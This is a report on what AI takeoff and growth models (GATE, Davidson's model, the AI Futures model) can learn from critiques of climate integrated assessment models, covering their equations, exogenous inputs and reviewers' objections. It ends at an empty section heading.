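# What AI scenario modelling can learn from critiques of climate integrated assessment models

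## How climate assessment models and shared scenarios are built

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that represents the economy, energy, land use and the climate in one set of equations. Researchers began building IAMs around 1990, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies on them to describe how the world might cut emissions and what that would cost. Critics have examined these models for about two decades. Much of the models' output follows from numbers that the modellers supply, such as how many people there will be in 2080, how fast incomes will grow and what a solar panel will cost. Models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up AI research or the economy by a large factor, are much newer, but they also calculate their results from a few assumed numbers, so their builders can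 learn from the debate over IAMs.

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018) divides integrated assessment models (IAMs) into two quite different kinds, simple and complex. The simple ones, called cost-benefit IAMs, fit in a spreadsheet and compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. The complex ones, called process-based IAMs, represent energy and land technologies in detail, and researchers mostly use them to work out how to meet a climate target that somebody else has chosen.

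### DICE: weighing costs against damage

The best-known small model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus has been revising for more than thirty years. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2023) gives the equations of the 2023 version. DICE treats the world as a single economy that makes one good, which people either consume or invest. The model runs in five-year steps and repeats the same loop of calculations at each step.

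It starts with output:

$$Q = (1-\Lambda)\,(1-\Omega)\,A\,K^{0.3}L^{0.7}$$

Here $K$ is the stock of capital, $L$ is population (also used as the workforce) and $A$ is productivity, or how much a given quantity of capital and labour can produce. The two brackets subtract what society spends on cutting emissions, $\Lambda$, and what it loses to warming, $\Omega$.

In the model, each thousand dollars of output in 2020 produces 0.291 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a ratio that at first falls by 1.5% a year regardless of climate policy. Land use and other greenhouse gases add to total emissions, and policy then removes a fraction of the total, $\mu$. The remaining emissions enter a simple carbon cycle, in which the air retains a growing share of each new tonne as cumulative emissions rise. More carbon dioxide in the air increases radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases keep in the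 climate system, measured in watts per square metre. Each doubling of the concentration adds 3.93 watts per square metre and, once ocean temperatures have adjusted, 3 °C of warming.

Warming then reduces output. The loss grows with the square of the temperature rise, $\Omega = 0.003467\,T^2$, and is about 3.1% of output at 3 °C. It also affects later steps, because a poorer world invests less. Five years later, that world has less capital, so it produces and emits a little less than it otherwise would.

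What remains is to choose $\mu$. Cutting emissions costs a share of output equal to $\theta\mu^{2.6}$, with $\theta$ at about 0.109 in 2020. Removing all emissions that year would have cost 11% of world output, while removing half would have cost only about 1.8%, because the exponent makes the last cuts much dearer than the first. A solver searches for the path of emission cuts and investment that gives the highest total welfare:

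$$W=\sum_t \frac{L(t)}{(1+\rho)^{t}}\cdot\frac{c(t)^{1-\varphi}}{1-\varphi},\qquad \rho=0.01,\quad \varphi=1.5$$

where $c$ is consumption per person and $t$ counts the years. The sum covers everyone alive in each period. It gives an extra dollar less weight when people are richer (that is the work of $\varphi$), and it gives later generations slightly less weight merely because they come later ($\rho$). Together with the assumed growth of incomes, the two parameters produce the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a model shrinks future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. In DICE-2023 it averages 3.9% between 2020 and 2100. At that rate a thousand dollars of damage in 2100 weighs about as much as 47 dollars in 2020, so it is easy to see why economists fight over it.

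Population shows what modellers mean by an exogenous assumption, a value or path that they set themselves and that nothing in the model can affect. In DICE the rule, in millions of people, is

$$L_{\text{next}} = L\left(\frac{10825}{L}\right)^{0.145}$$

which turns the 7,753 million of 2020 into roughly 8,140 million in 2025 and then creeps up towards 10.8 billion. Temperature does not appear in the rule, and neither does income. A run that ends with 6 °C of warming therefore has exactly as many people in it as a run that ends with 2 °C. Capital, on the other hand, is an endogenous variable: the model computes it, and it shrinks when damage rises.

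The modeller decides where the line between the two falls, and can move it. Earlier versions of DICE treated methane and most other gases as exogenous. Barrage and Nordhaus brought nearly all of them inside the model, because that simplification no longer works in scenarios where carbon dioxide emissions approach zero and the other gases make up much of the remaining problem. They leave out technology that improves in response to policy, though they count it among the market failures "of the greatest importance", and they concede that century-long projections rest on "very thin evidence". They argue that a small model suits some questions better than a big one. It can show the trade-off between consumption now and consumption later, and it runs fast enough (eleven scenarios of 500 years each in twelve seconds) for a researcher to vary all the uncertain values at once.

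### REMIND: searching for the cheapest route

DICE represents the alternatives to fossil fuels as a "backstop technology", defined by the price at which it could replace all fossil fuels, and does not model power stations. Estimating how many wind farms a 2 °C world needs takes a process-based IAM, such as REMIND, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. *REMIND2.1* (Baumstark, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with twelve world regions and more than 50 technologies for turning coal, oil, gas, uranium, sunlight, wind, water and biomass into usable energy and delivering it. These technologies are linked to an economic core that resembles the one in DICE. The economy needs energy for transport, buildings and industry, and the cost of supplying that energy is subtracted from the economy's output.

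In outline, a run with a carbon limit starts with the modeller setting a carbon budget, which the IAM Consortium's *What are IAMs* describes as a common stand-in for a temperature target. For a world that stays well below 2 °C, the usual budget in REMIND is 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2011 until net emissions reach zero. The solver then finds the investments that maximise each region's welfare over the whole century at provisional prices. Next, the program compares the regions' planned imports and exports and adjusts world prices to close the gaps. It also adds up emissions and raises the carbon price if the total exceeds the budget. The procedure repeats until markets balance and emissions stay within the budget, which takes between one and a few hours. By default the model leaves out damage from warming, so maximising welfare amounts to reaching the target at the least economic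 cost.

The solver treats all years at once, so decision-makers in the model have perfect foresight, meaning they know the whole future path. A utility deciding what to build in 2025 already takes account of the carbon price in 2060. Carbon Brief gives the example of a coal plant that may be the cheapest source of power today but is not built because a future carbon price would force it to close early. Other models are "myopic" and solve each period without regard to the next, so in them the same plant can be built and later forced to close. MESSAGE, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, has perfect foresight like REMIND, though it comes from an engineering tradition and attaches a simpler model of the economy to a detailed energy system. The Dutch IMAGE and the American GCAM solve one period at a time.

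Models with perfect foresight assume that energy companies know the future, although nobody who builds them believes this. Baumstark and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to find the best possible outcome, which serves as a benchmark for judging messier policies. They add that the obvious alternative, assuming that investors expect today's prices to last for ever, produces sharp swings in prices and investment. REMIND can also run with deliberately false expectations, for instance to study the cost of delay.

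In REMIND, economic growth is an input to the baseline, the scenario against which modellers measure the effect of a policy. The model calculates gross domestic product (GDP) from labour, capital and energy, using an equation called a production function. But the modellers take a GDP path from outside the model and adjust the equation's efficiency terms, for each period and region, until the model reproduces that path. Climate policy can then move GDP away from the path, but only through changes such as more expensive energy.

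The two models divide inputs from results like this:

| | DICE-2023 | REMIND 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Exogenous, levelling off near 10.8 billion | Exogenous, from shared scenarios |
| Economic growth | Computed, but with exogenous productivity | Tuned to an exogenous path in the baseline |
| Energy technologies | One price for replacing all fossil fuels | More than 50, some of which get cheaper with use |
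| Limit on warming | Optional; otherwise a result | Set in advance, usually as a carbon budget |
| Damage from warming | Subtracted from output | Ignored by default |

### Five storylines for everyone

If every team chose its own population and income figures, nobody could tell whether two models' results differed because of how they represent energy or because they assumed different populations. The research community therefore agreed on a common set of inputs, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) gives an overview of them.

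The designers of the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) placed them on two axes: how hard it would be to cut emissions (mitigation), and how hard it would be to live with the warming that happens anyway (adaptation). In SSP1, the world turns towards sustainability, and both are fairly easy. In SSP3, rival regions turn inward, and both are hard. In SSP4, inequality is high, so a capable elite can cut emissions but the poor cannot protect themselves from warming. In SSP5, the world is rich and runs on fossil fuels, so it can afford sea walls but struggles to give up coal. SSP2 is intermediate on both axes.

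Each pathway began as a story in prose. Groups of five to ten experts turned the stories into "input tables", which describe in words such as "low" or "high" how technology, lifestyles and resources develop. Demographers then produced one population projection for each story. Three teams of economists produced GDP projections, and the organisers picked one team's set as the standard, or "marker". Six process-based IAMs used the population and marker GDP figures to calculate energy use, land use and emissions. The organisers again chose one model's version of each story as its marker: IMAGE for SSP1, MESSAGE for SSP2, the Japanese AIM for SSP3, GCAM for SSP4 and REMIND for SSP5.

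Without new climate policy, carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 range from 25 billion to more than 120 billion tonnes a year across the five stories. The carbon price needed to meet a target in line with 2 °C also differs by a factor of about three among the marker scenarios, and many models could not reach that target from the more difficult starting points.

The SSPs do not specify how far the climate changes, so researchers pair them with the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). These earlier scenarios are named for their approximate radiative forcing in 2100, which is 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre. The pairing forms a grid, with stories along one side and forcing levels along the other. To fill a cell, a team takes a story and tightens climate policy in its IAM until a simple climate model gives the target forcing. SSP1-2.6, for example, is the sustainable world with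 enough policy to hold forcing to 2.6 watts per square metre. Some cells stay empty because no model can reach the forcing level under that story's assumptions.

The modelling teams share figures for population and GDP, but they share most other inputs only as verbal descriptions. Carbon Brief points out that each team chooses its own numbers for a "medium" technology cost, partly because one model needs a single figure while another needs separate costs for building, running and dismantling a plant. Each story's marker scenario also comes from a different IAM, so a comparison of the SSP1 and SSP5 markers reflects differences between IMAGE and REMIND as well as between the two stories. Riahi and colleagues say that the markers are not central estimates and that other models' versions of each story help to show how robust it is. But not every model ran every story. IMAGE and MESSAGE ran only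 the first three, and REMIND ran the first, second and fifth.

### From storyline to impact study

Most people who use these scenarios never run an IAM themselves. They use results that have passed through several research groups. SSP5, for example, assumes that incomes grow rapidly. Economists turn this assumption into a table of GDP projections, and the REMIND team adjusts productivity in its model until the model reproduces the table. Higher incomes raise the demand for energy, and the SSP5 storyline assumes heavy use of fossil fuels, so the run ends in very high emissions. Other researchers adjust those emissions to match historical records and pass them, along with maps of land use, to the groups that run Earth system models, which are large physical simulations of the atmosphere, ocean and land. These models produce temperature and rainfall on a grid. Specialists correct known biases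 and refine the grid to a local scale, and a hydrologist uses the result to estimate floods along a particular river in 2080.

By then the income assumption is no longer visible, because the rainfall file contains no GDP figures. The hydrologist cannot tell from it whether the warming came from rich consumers, a large population or slow progress in solar power. This does not matter for the physics, because a given amount of forcing has much the same effect whatever caused it. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who designed the latest round of scenarios for climate models, call the storylines behind their emissions "illustrative" for that reason. Many different societies could produce the same emissions, and Van Vuuren and colleagues want researchers to combine one climate run with several social futures.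 But how likely a flood is, and what it would cost, depend on the social and economic assumptions that the hydrologist's reader can no longer see. Thousands of studies like the hydrologist's used SSP5-8.5, the highest of the earlier scenarios, whose emissions Van Vuuren and colleagues now judge implausible.

A second assumption, that climate change does no harm to economic growth, disappears in the same way. IAMs leave the harm out because impact researchers add it later, and including it at both stages would count it twice. The scenarios are therefore plausible only, in the words of the 2026 design, "conditional on the assumption of no climate change impacts". This condition matters most in the hottest scenarios. An estimate that warming will cost a country 5% of its GDP in 2090 means 5% of the GDP that economists projected for a world where warming did no damage.

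The chain is also slow. In the previous round, getting from the first IAM runs to the final climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, and the impact studies could start only after that. The IAM projections were already somewhat out of date when the climate results arrived. The present round is quicker. IAM teams began in September 2024, and climate modellers planned to start on the first scenarios in spring 2026.

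### The complaints and the standing reply

Two reviews collect criticisms of these models. *A Review of Criticisms of Integrated Assessment Models and Proposed Approaches* (Gambhir et al., 2019) concentrates on process-based models and identifies about ten criticisms. Several concern inputs. Outsiders cannot easily see which assumptions drive a result, and some of the visible ones are out of date: one project's documentation put large solar plants at 3,500 dollars per kilowatt in 2020, when the typical figure by the time of the review was closer to 1,000. The estimated cost of climate policy also depends heavily on the baseline used. Other criticisms concern what the equations leave out, such as innovation, how people actually behave, and the weak institutions and markets of many poorer countries. The models also rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century with techniques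 that hardly exist at scale. Some published pathways need carbon prices of tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a tonne, which the models allow but no parliament would accept.

When a scenario reports a large gain in energy efficiency, readers often cannot tell whether the model selected efficiency because it was cheap or the modeller wrote it into the storyline. If the modeller wrote it in, the reported gain is an assumption rather than a finding.

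*Exploring the possibility space* (Keppo, Butnar and colleagues, 2021), written by a team that includes several IAM builders, groups the criticisms under six headings: the variety of actors, the spread of technology, capital markets, feedback between energy and the economy, the policies that scenarios assume, and the way people interpret and use the results. The team's general answer is that IAMs have developed in very different directions, while critics tend to treat them as one thing. This answer is fair but limited. The complaint that damage figures are invented applies to DICE but not to a standard REMIND run, which has no damage figures, and the complaint about perfect foresight does not apply to GCAM.

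The modellers also reply that they are not making predictions. They distinguish between a scenario (a coherent possible future), a projection (a model's result given its assumptions) and a forecast (a claim about what will happen). Baumstark and colleagues say that their scenarios "are not to be understood as forecasts". Detlef van Vuuren, who leads much of the shared scenario work, made the same point to Carbon Brief in 2018 and added that the models do not provide blueprints for policymakers.

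Because the scenarios are conditional statements, the simple charge that the models got the future wrong fails. This is a weaker answer to complaints about inputs, since readers can use a conditional statement only if they can see its conditions, and the hydrologist's reader cannot. Using several models doesn't help either when they share the same inputs. The six IAMs behind the SSPs differ in how they solve, which technologies they include and how far ahead they assume investors can see, but for any one SSP narrative they all use the same population figure for 2100.

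Gambhir and colleagues consider whether to scrap the models, transform them, or supplement them with other methods, and they mainly favour supplementing them. They argue that without an IAM, a critic who wants the world to manage without carbon removal has no systematic way to work out the cost of the faster emission cuts needed instead. They also ask teams to vary each key input in turn and publish how much the results change, which is easier than building a new model. They found that this was still not common practice in 2019.

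## How AI takeoff and growth models are built, and how they differ from climate models

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is the closest in design to a climate IAM among models of how AI might affect research and the economy. The research group Epoch AI released it in March 2025 and calls it an integrated assessment model. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three modules. The first turns investment into computing power, the second determines which tasks AI can do with that power, and the third turns the work of people and AI into economic output. Part of the output is then reinvested in the first module.

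### GATE: from investment to computing power

GATE measures progress in AI by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If programmers find a way to train an equally good system with half the operations, effective compute doubles even if the hardware stays the same.

Three kinds of spending raise it. Buying chips adds to the stock, hardware research lets each dollar buy more operations, and software research makes each operation go further. Better software improves every chip already installed, but better hardware improves only the chips that people buy afterwards. With Epoch AI's default values, the equation for software is

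$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=\theta\,S^{-0.32}\,I^{0.14}$$

where $S$ is software efficiency, the left side is its yearly growth rate, $I$ is yearly spending on software research, and $\theta$ is a constant that makes growth start at 70% a year. Doubling the spending raises the growth rate by only about 10%. Each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 20%, because the easy improvements are gone. Together the two exponents set the returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given rise in research effort yields as a technology advances. Hardware follows an equation of the same form.

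This equation includes research spending but not researchers, so AI can speed up research in GATE only by making the world richer, which leaves more to spend on research. An AI system that has better ideas than its human colleagues does not change $\dot S$.

Several limits constrain growth in the first module. Software and hardware progress both slow as they approach ceilings that the modellers set. Epoch AI calls the software ceiling "highly speculative" and lets users set it anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times the efficiency of 2025. The default is 10,000 times in the paper's parameter table but 100,000 times in the explanation underneath. Chips cost much more when the world tries to expand the stock quickly, because a new chip factory takes about two years to build. Each year, 30% of the stock wears out. A limit on waste heat also caps total computing at $2\times10^{38}$ operations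 a year, which would take roughly 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

### GATE: from computing power to output

The second module ranks all the tasks that make up human work from easiest to hardest for AI. Modellers then set the effective compute needed to train a system that can do all of them. The default is $10^{36.5}$ FLOP, about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Epoch AI took this figure from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated it from the human brain and from evolution. Users can choose any value from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$, a 100-million-fold range.

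At the start, AI can do 10% of tasks. That share stays constant until training runs reach a threshold below the full requirement, then rises by equal amounts with each tenfold increase in compute. If the threshold is six tenfold steps below the default full requirement, the share stays at 10% until a training run reaches $10^{30.5}$ FLOP, then rises by 15 percentage points with each further tenfold increase. Epoch AI chose this shape because it is easy to work with, and the model would also work with any other rising curve. Using more compute to run a system can also let it do harder tasks. Under the default settings, this can have the same effect as making the training run up to 300 times larger.

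The model then converts computing power into "digital workers". It divides the computing assigned to each task by the amount needed to match one person. The easiest tasks need $10^{15}$ operations a year for each digital worker, and the hardest need a billion times as many.

The third module resembles the DICE equations, although the comparison is not Epoch AI's. DICE multiplies productivity by $K^{0.3}L^{0.7}$. GATE's default is $K^{0.35}N^{0.65}$, where $N$ combines the work of people and digital workers across all tasks. How they combine depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. GATE sets it at about 0.6 between tasks, which is low, so tasks that AI cannot do limit total output.

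By this equation, if AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks, while capital stays fixed and people stay in their old jobs, output is only double that of an economy where people do everything. If AI can do 90% of tasks, output rises tenfold, and the brake disappears as AI takes over the last tasks. Most growth in GATE therefore comes late. By default, GATE also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to tasks it can't do, which weakens the brake. Users can instead assume that nobody ever moves.

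As in DICE, an imaginary planner divides each year's output to maximise welfare over time. Here, the planner splits it among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research. The planner has perfect foresight and discounts future welfare at 5% a year.

Two optional add-ons weaken this planner. The first represents companies investing too little in research because they keep only part of its benefit. It makes the planner underestimate the returns to research and stick to its original plan even as those returns turn out higher than expected. The second represents doubt about how far automation will go. The planner considers several automation curves that are identical at first, but all except one flatten out before AI can do everything. As evidence arrives, the planner drops the curves that no longer fit. The true curve always reaches full automation, so users can study the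 effects of investors' doubts about full automation, but they can't use this add-on to study a world in which those doubts are correct.

### GATE's results and its reviewers

Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the level at the time. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the model usually produces enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Modelled economic growth during the transition is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. In the default run, the model's planner puts 20% of world output into AI immediately, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

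Epoch AI's user documentation describes these results as "conditional forecasts", not as what the group expects. Climate modellers would call them projections. The documentation also warns that the solver sometimes fails to find the best plan, so a surprising result may reflect a numerical fault rather than anything about AI. It advises users who get such a result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists.

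Epoch AI published two outside reviews of GATE. In one, the economist Ben Golub expected the model's treatment of technology to become a benchmark. He singled out its distinction between software progress, which improves all chips, and hardware progress, which improves only new ones, and he welcomed its attention to bottlenecks. His main worry was that GATE uses one constant for the relationship between human and AI work, even though AI systems that start by doing routine work for experienced staff may end up supervising or replacing them. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if this relationship changed over time.

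Golub also questioned the externalities add-on, which assumes that society does too little AI research because companies ignore the benefits to others. But companies also ignore the harms to others, and Golub mentioned loss of control of weapons, biohazards and political instability. If the harms outweigh the benefits, society does too much AI research, and slowing down would be an improvement. DICE has a term for the damage that production causes, but GATE's output equation does not, so more AI is always better for GATE's planner.

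Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was harsher. In *Comments from Ryan* he praised how GATE models AI revenue paying for chip factories. But he objected that Epoch AI had made "fatal assumptions" on the hardest questions about takeoff, such as how much better AI gets at research and whether it could build factories faster, and that these assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. When he ran the preset for the 95th percentile, the results were much less aggressive than his median expectation, and he suspected that no choice of settings would reproduce his view. Greenblatt had spent about three hours on the review and had skimmed parts of the paper, but the software equation supports his objection about research. With an exponent of 0.14, spending ten times as much on software research improves software only about 1.4 times as fast.

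Epoch AI acknowledges many of its model's gaps. Effective compute treats all algorithmic progress as a single quantity, although progress that reduces the compute needed for existing tasks differs from progress that makes new tasks possible. The model omits data. Its set of tasks is fixed, so people never find new kinds of work, and it does not separate office work from manual work that would need robots. It also holds productivity outside AI constant, which leaves out the effects of any drugs or materials that AI might discover. Epoch AI explains that including such discoveries would, for many settings, make growth accelerate without bound, and the model's planner cannot handle infinite future consumption. Some of these gaps make the results too high and others make them too low.

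GATE also has no market, so it has no wages, prices or interest rates. Epoch AI regrets this partly because market prices reflect expectations about the future and would allow an earlier check on the model. Epoch AI's FAQ also acknowledges that GATE works poorly near and after full automation. Larger training runs are valuable in the model mainly because they let AI do more human tasks. Once AI can do them all, the planner stops training, whereas a real company might keep training AI to do things that no human can.

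### Models of takeoff

GATE took several of its parts from an older model by Tom Davidson, who was then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) examines whether human-level AI will arrive suddenly or after years of systems that are nearly as capable. His model measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

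The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out Davidson's three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and in each AI gradually takes over tasks from people. Their output in one period determines how much capital, compute and automation there is in the next. AI therefore does research in this model, but not in GATE. Davidson's model also has no planner who sees the future. Instead, investment in AI picks up when people "wake up" to its economic potential. The number of workers and general productivity are set outside the model.

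Modellers draw the inputs at random thousands of times and report the distribution of the resulting dates, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Davidson's model gave a median date of 2045 for AI that can do all cognitive work and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, though these figures are now out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, credits the model with making the assumptions behind any takeoff prediction explicit. It adds that the speed and ceiling of research automation are highly uncertain and dominate the results.

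The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, models the leading AI company but not the wider economy. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the first version of the model, from December 2025. The group sets in advance how the company's computing power and human workforce change over time. The model then computes how fast the company's software improves and how much AI contributes to that improvement.

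A model run has three stages. The first ends with an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. But coding is only part of research, and faster coding helps less and less when there is too little computing power to run the experiments. The second stage therefore tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI matches the best human researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help.

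Whether the third stage speeds up or slows down depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. In the December 2025 version, with the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the builders, better taste alone did not produce a speed-up. Each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research took 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of runs, the doublings became faster.

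The group admits that only some inputs are based on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses". The least certain input was the threshold at which AI counts as an Automated Coder. The first version set this threshold using the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of coding task that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace all programmers. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It is also unclear whether the time horizon grows at a steady rate or ever faster. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the input governing this could move the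 arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Thomas Kwa, who wrote that note, built an alternative model with 8 inputs instead of 33. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032. Most of its inputs are also educated guesses, but there are few enough that a reader can check which ones matter. The two that do are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much extra capability it takes to automate the next share of the work.

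In August, the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One is based on revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version shows how the uplift method works. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He judged that the gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The August version also takes into account that a company must train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which makes the very fastest takeoffs less likely.

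The latest forecasts, from November, use the model in a new way. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, well above what their model had led them to expect. They kept the model's equations but discarded the runs that did not match this figure. In the remaining runs, the median date for AI that equals the best human researchers is February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match an estimate for May 2026. Filtering runs updates a model quickly but cannot correct a wrong equation. Lifland and colleagues list possible reasons for the mismatch, including faults in the model, but reach no firm conclusion.

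### Two economists' models

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates the gain in productivity without a simulation, by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. Acemoglu starts from studies in which about a fifth of work is exposed to AI and businesses would find it profitable to automate a little under a quarter of that within ten years, or about 4.6% of all work. With an average cost saving of about 14%, productivity rises by roughly 0.7% over the decade. Extra investment also raises output somewhat. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes the midpoint of Acemoglu's range as 1.25% in total over ten years, or 0.12% a year.

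GATE's growth rates are so much higher mainly because the two models take different things as given. Acemoglu fixes AI's capabilities at the level found in the studies and estimates their economic value. His calculation doesn't let AI improve or let profits from AI pay for better AI. The estimate is reasonable if AI stays roughly as it was when the studies came out, but the same multiplication would give a much larger number with other inputs.

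In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model several scenarios instead of giving a single estimate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) They rank tasks by complexity and choose how fast automation advances to more complex ones. Wages can rise for ever if there is always enough work too complex for machines. If human abilities have an upper limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces the build-up of capital, leaving too many workers competing for the remaining tasks. Like Davidson and Epoch AI, Korinek and Suh assume that more computing power lets AI do more complex work.

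| Model | Set from outside | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | Population, productivity outside AI, compute needed for full automation, how far tasks can replace each other | Investment, chips, hardware and software efficiency, tasks automated, output |
| Davidson | Labour, general productivity, compute needed for full automation | Capital, effective compute, tasks automated in production and research, output |
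| AI Futures | Computing power and human staff of the leading company, the level that counts as an Automated Coder | Software progress, AI's contribution to research, dates of milestones |
| Acemoglu | Share of work affected, cost saving on it | Gain in productivity and output over ten years |
| Korinek and Suh | Complexity of tasks, speed of automation | Output, wages, capital |

### Where the resemblance to climate models ends

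The models in the table have the same basic structure as IAMs, but they differ in ways that affect which criticisms of IAMs also apply to them. The contrasts below are this report's inferences from how the two kinds of model work, not findings by the models' builders.

One difference is that AI models contain nothing like climate physics. DICE takes its figure for the warming effect of carbon dioxide from outside economics, and a critic can reject every economic assumption in an IAM and still use the climate runs. The nearest thing in AI is the scaling law, a measured relationship between the computing power used in training and a system's performance. But scaling laws don't give the share of paid work that AI can do. To get from performance to automation, Epoch AI assumes a curve, and the AI Futures Project makes a judgement about how much uplift is enough to replace programmers. A critic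 who rejects that step has very little of either model left. The physical limits in GATE don't help much, because the heat limit is about twenty billion times the model's starting computing power.

AI modellers can check their forecasts sooner than climate modellers can. IAMs run to 2100, so their builders will not live to see most of the results tested. GATE's solver plans over an even longer period, 160 years, to produce results for 80, but people use it to study events in the first two decades. The AI Futures Project's forecasts concern the next few years, so slow-moving inputs such as world population hardly matter and errors show up quickly. The group revised its forecasts in April, August and November of 2026. A review process that took as long as the last round of climate scenarios would be useless for AI, because the models would be out of date before it finished.

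Anyone can look up climate model inputs such as the price of a solar panel or the population of India, but some of the most important inputs to the takeoff models come from inside AI companies, which choose what to release. For coding uplift, Kokotajlo had an Anthropic staff survey with an average of 4, a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2, and a private estimate of 1.7 from Greenblatt for AI research work as a whole. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues thought the Anthropic staff were probably too optimistic. Kokotajlo settled on 2, and outsiders who disagree with that choice cannot collect better data.

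AI modellers also have no equivalent of the IPCC, and no common inputs like the SSPs. Epoch AI notes that the field lacks a shared collection of models and regular comparisons of their past performance and predictions. The models' dates refer to different events, because GATE runs until AI can do all tasks in the economy, Davidson's model until it can do all cognitive tasks, and Kwa's until it can do 99% of AI research.

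Most of what the modellers share comes from each other's work. Davidson built on Cotra's framework and put the median compute needed for full automation at $10^{36}$ FLOP. Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and ran its simulations, as its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes. For GATE, Epoch AI then borrowed Davidson's idea of a gap between the first new automation and the last, and took its own figure of $10^{36.5}$ FLOP from Cotra. If GATE and Davidson's model give similar dates, that is partly because both start from Cotra's 2020 estimate.

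## Population and economic growth as fixed inputs

Each of the five SSPs supplies an IAM with figures for each country's future population and income per person. Small errors in the yearly growth rates compound into large errors by 2100. If income per person grows by 1% a year instead of an assumed 2%, then after 75 years it will be about half the projected level.

### Where the figures come from

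Demographers made the first SSP population projections in 2013, using data up to 2012. They project each country's population by age, sex and education, with different assumptions for each storyline. Economists then use these figures to project income, since in their models a better-educated workforce produces more. They also assume that poorer countries gradually catch up with richer ones, quickly in SSP1 and SSP5 and slowly in SSP3, where rival regions trade less.

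Revisions have been slow and partial. In *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections*, K.C., Dhakad and colleagues (2024) report that a 2018 update of the population projections never entered the shared database. Their own update uses newer trends in births and deaths but keeps the original long-term assumptions. Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024), who produce the income projections of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), set out to revisit the main assumptions "but NOT storylines". Crespo Cuaresma (2024), presenting another team's figures, reports that projected income per person is now lower on average in all the scenarios. The demographers expect less progress in education, and the economists expect smaller productivity gains and slower catching up.

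*SSP economic growth projections* (Koch and Leimbach, 2023) adds recent data, including the effects of the pandemic, but adjusts the paths to match the original end-of-century income figures, to preserve the storylines. Oddly, if the new data put a country below its old path, the projections assume faster growth in later decades than before, so that the country reaches the same end point.

New figures also take time to reach the models. The current release (IIASA, *Basic Drivers*, 2025) dates from May 2025. That October, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was still proposing to replace the 2013 figures in GCAM, one of the large IAMs (PNNL, *Core Model Proposal #399*, 2025).

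The main limitation is that a population or growth path fixed in advance cannot respond to warming, policy or new technology during a model run, and better data would not change this. KC (2024), one of the demographers, acknowledges that population depends on forces, such as climate change, that nobody can predict with confidence.

### Twelve years of growth against the baselines

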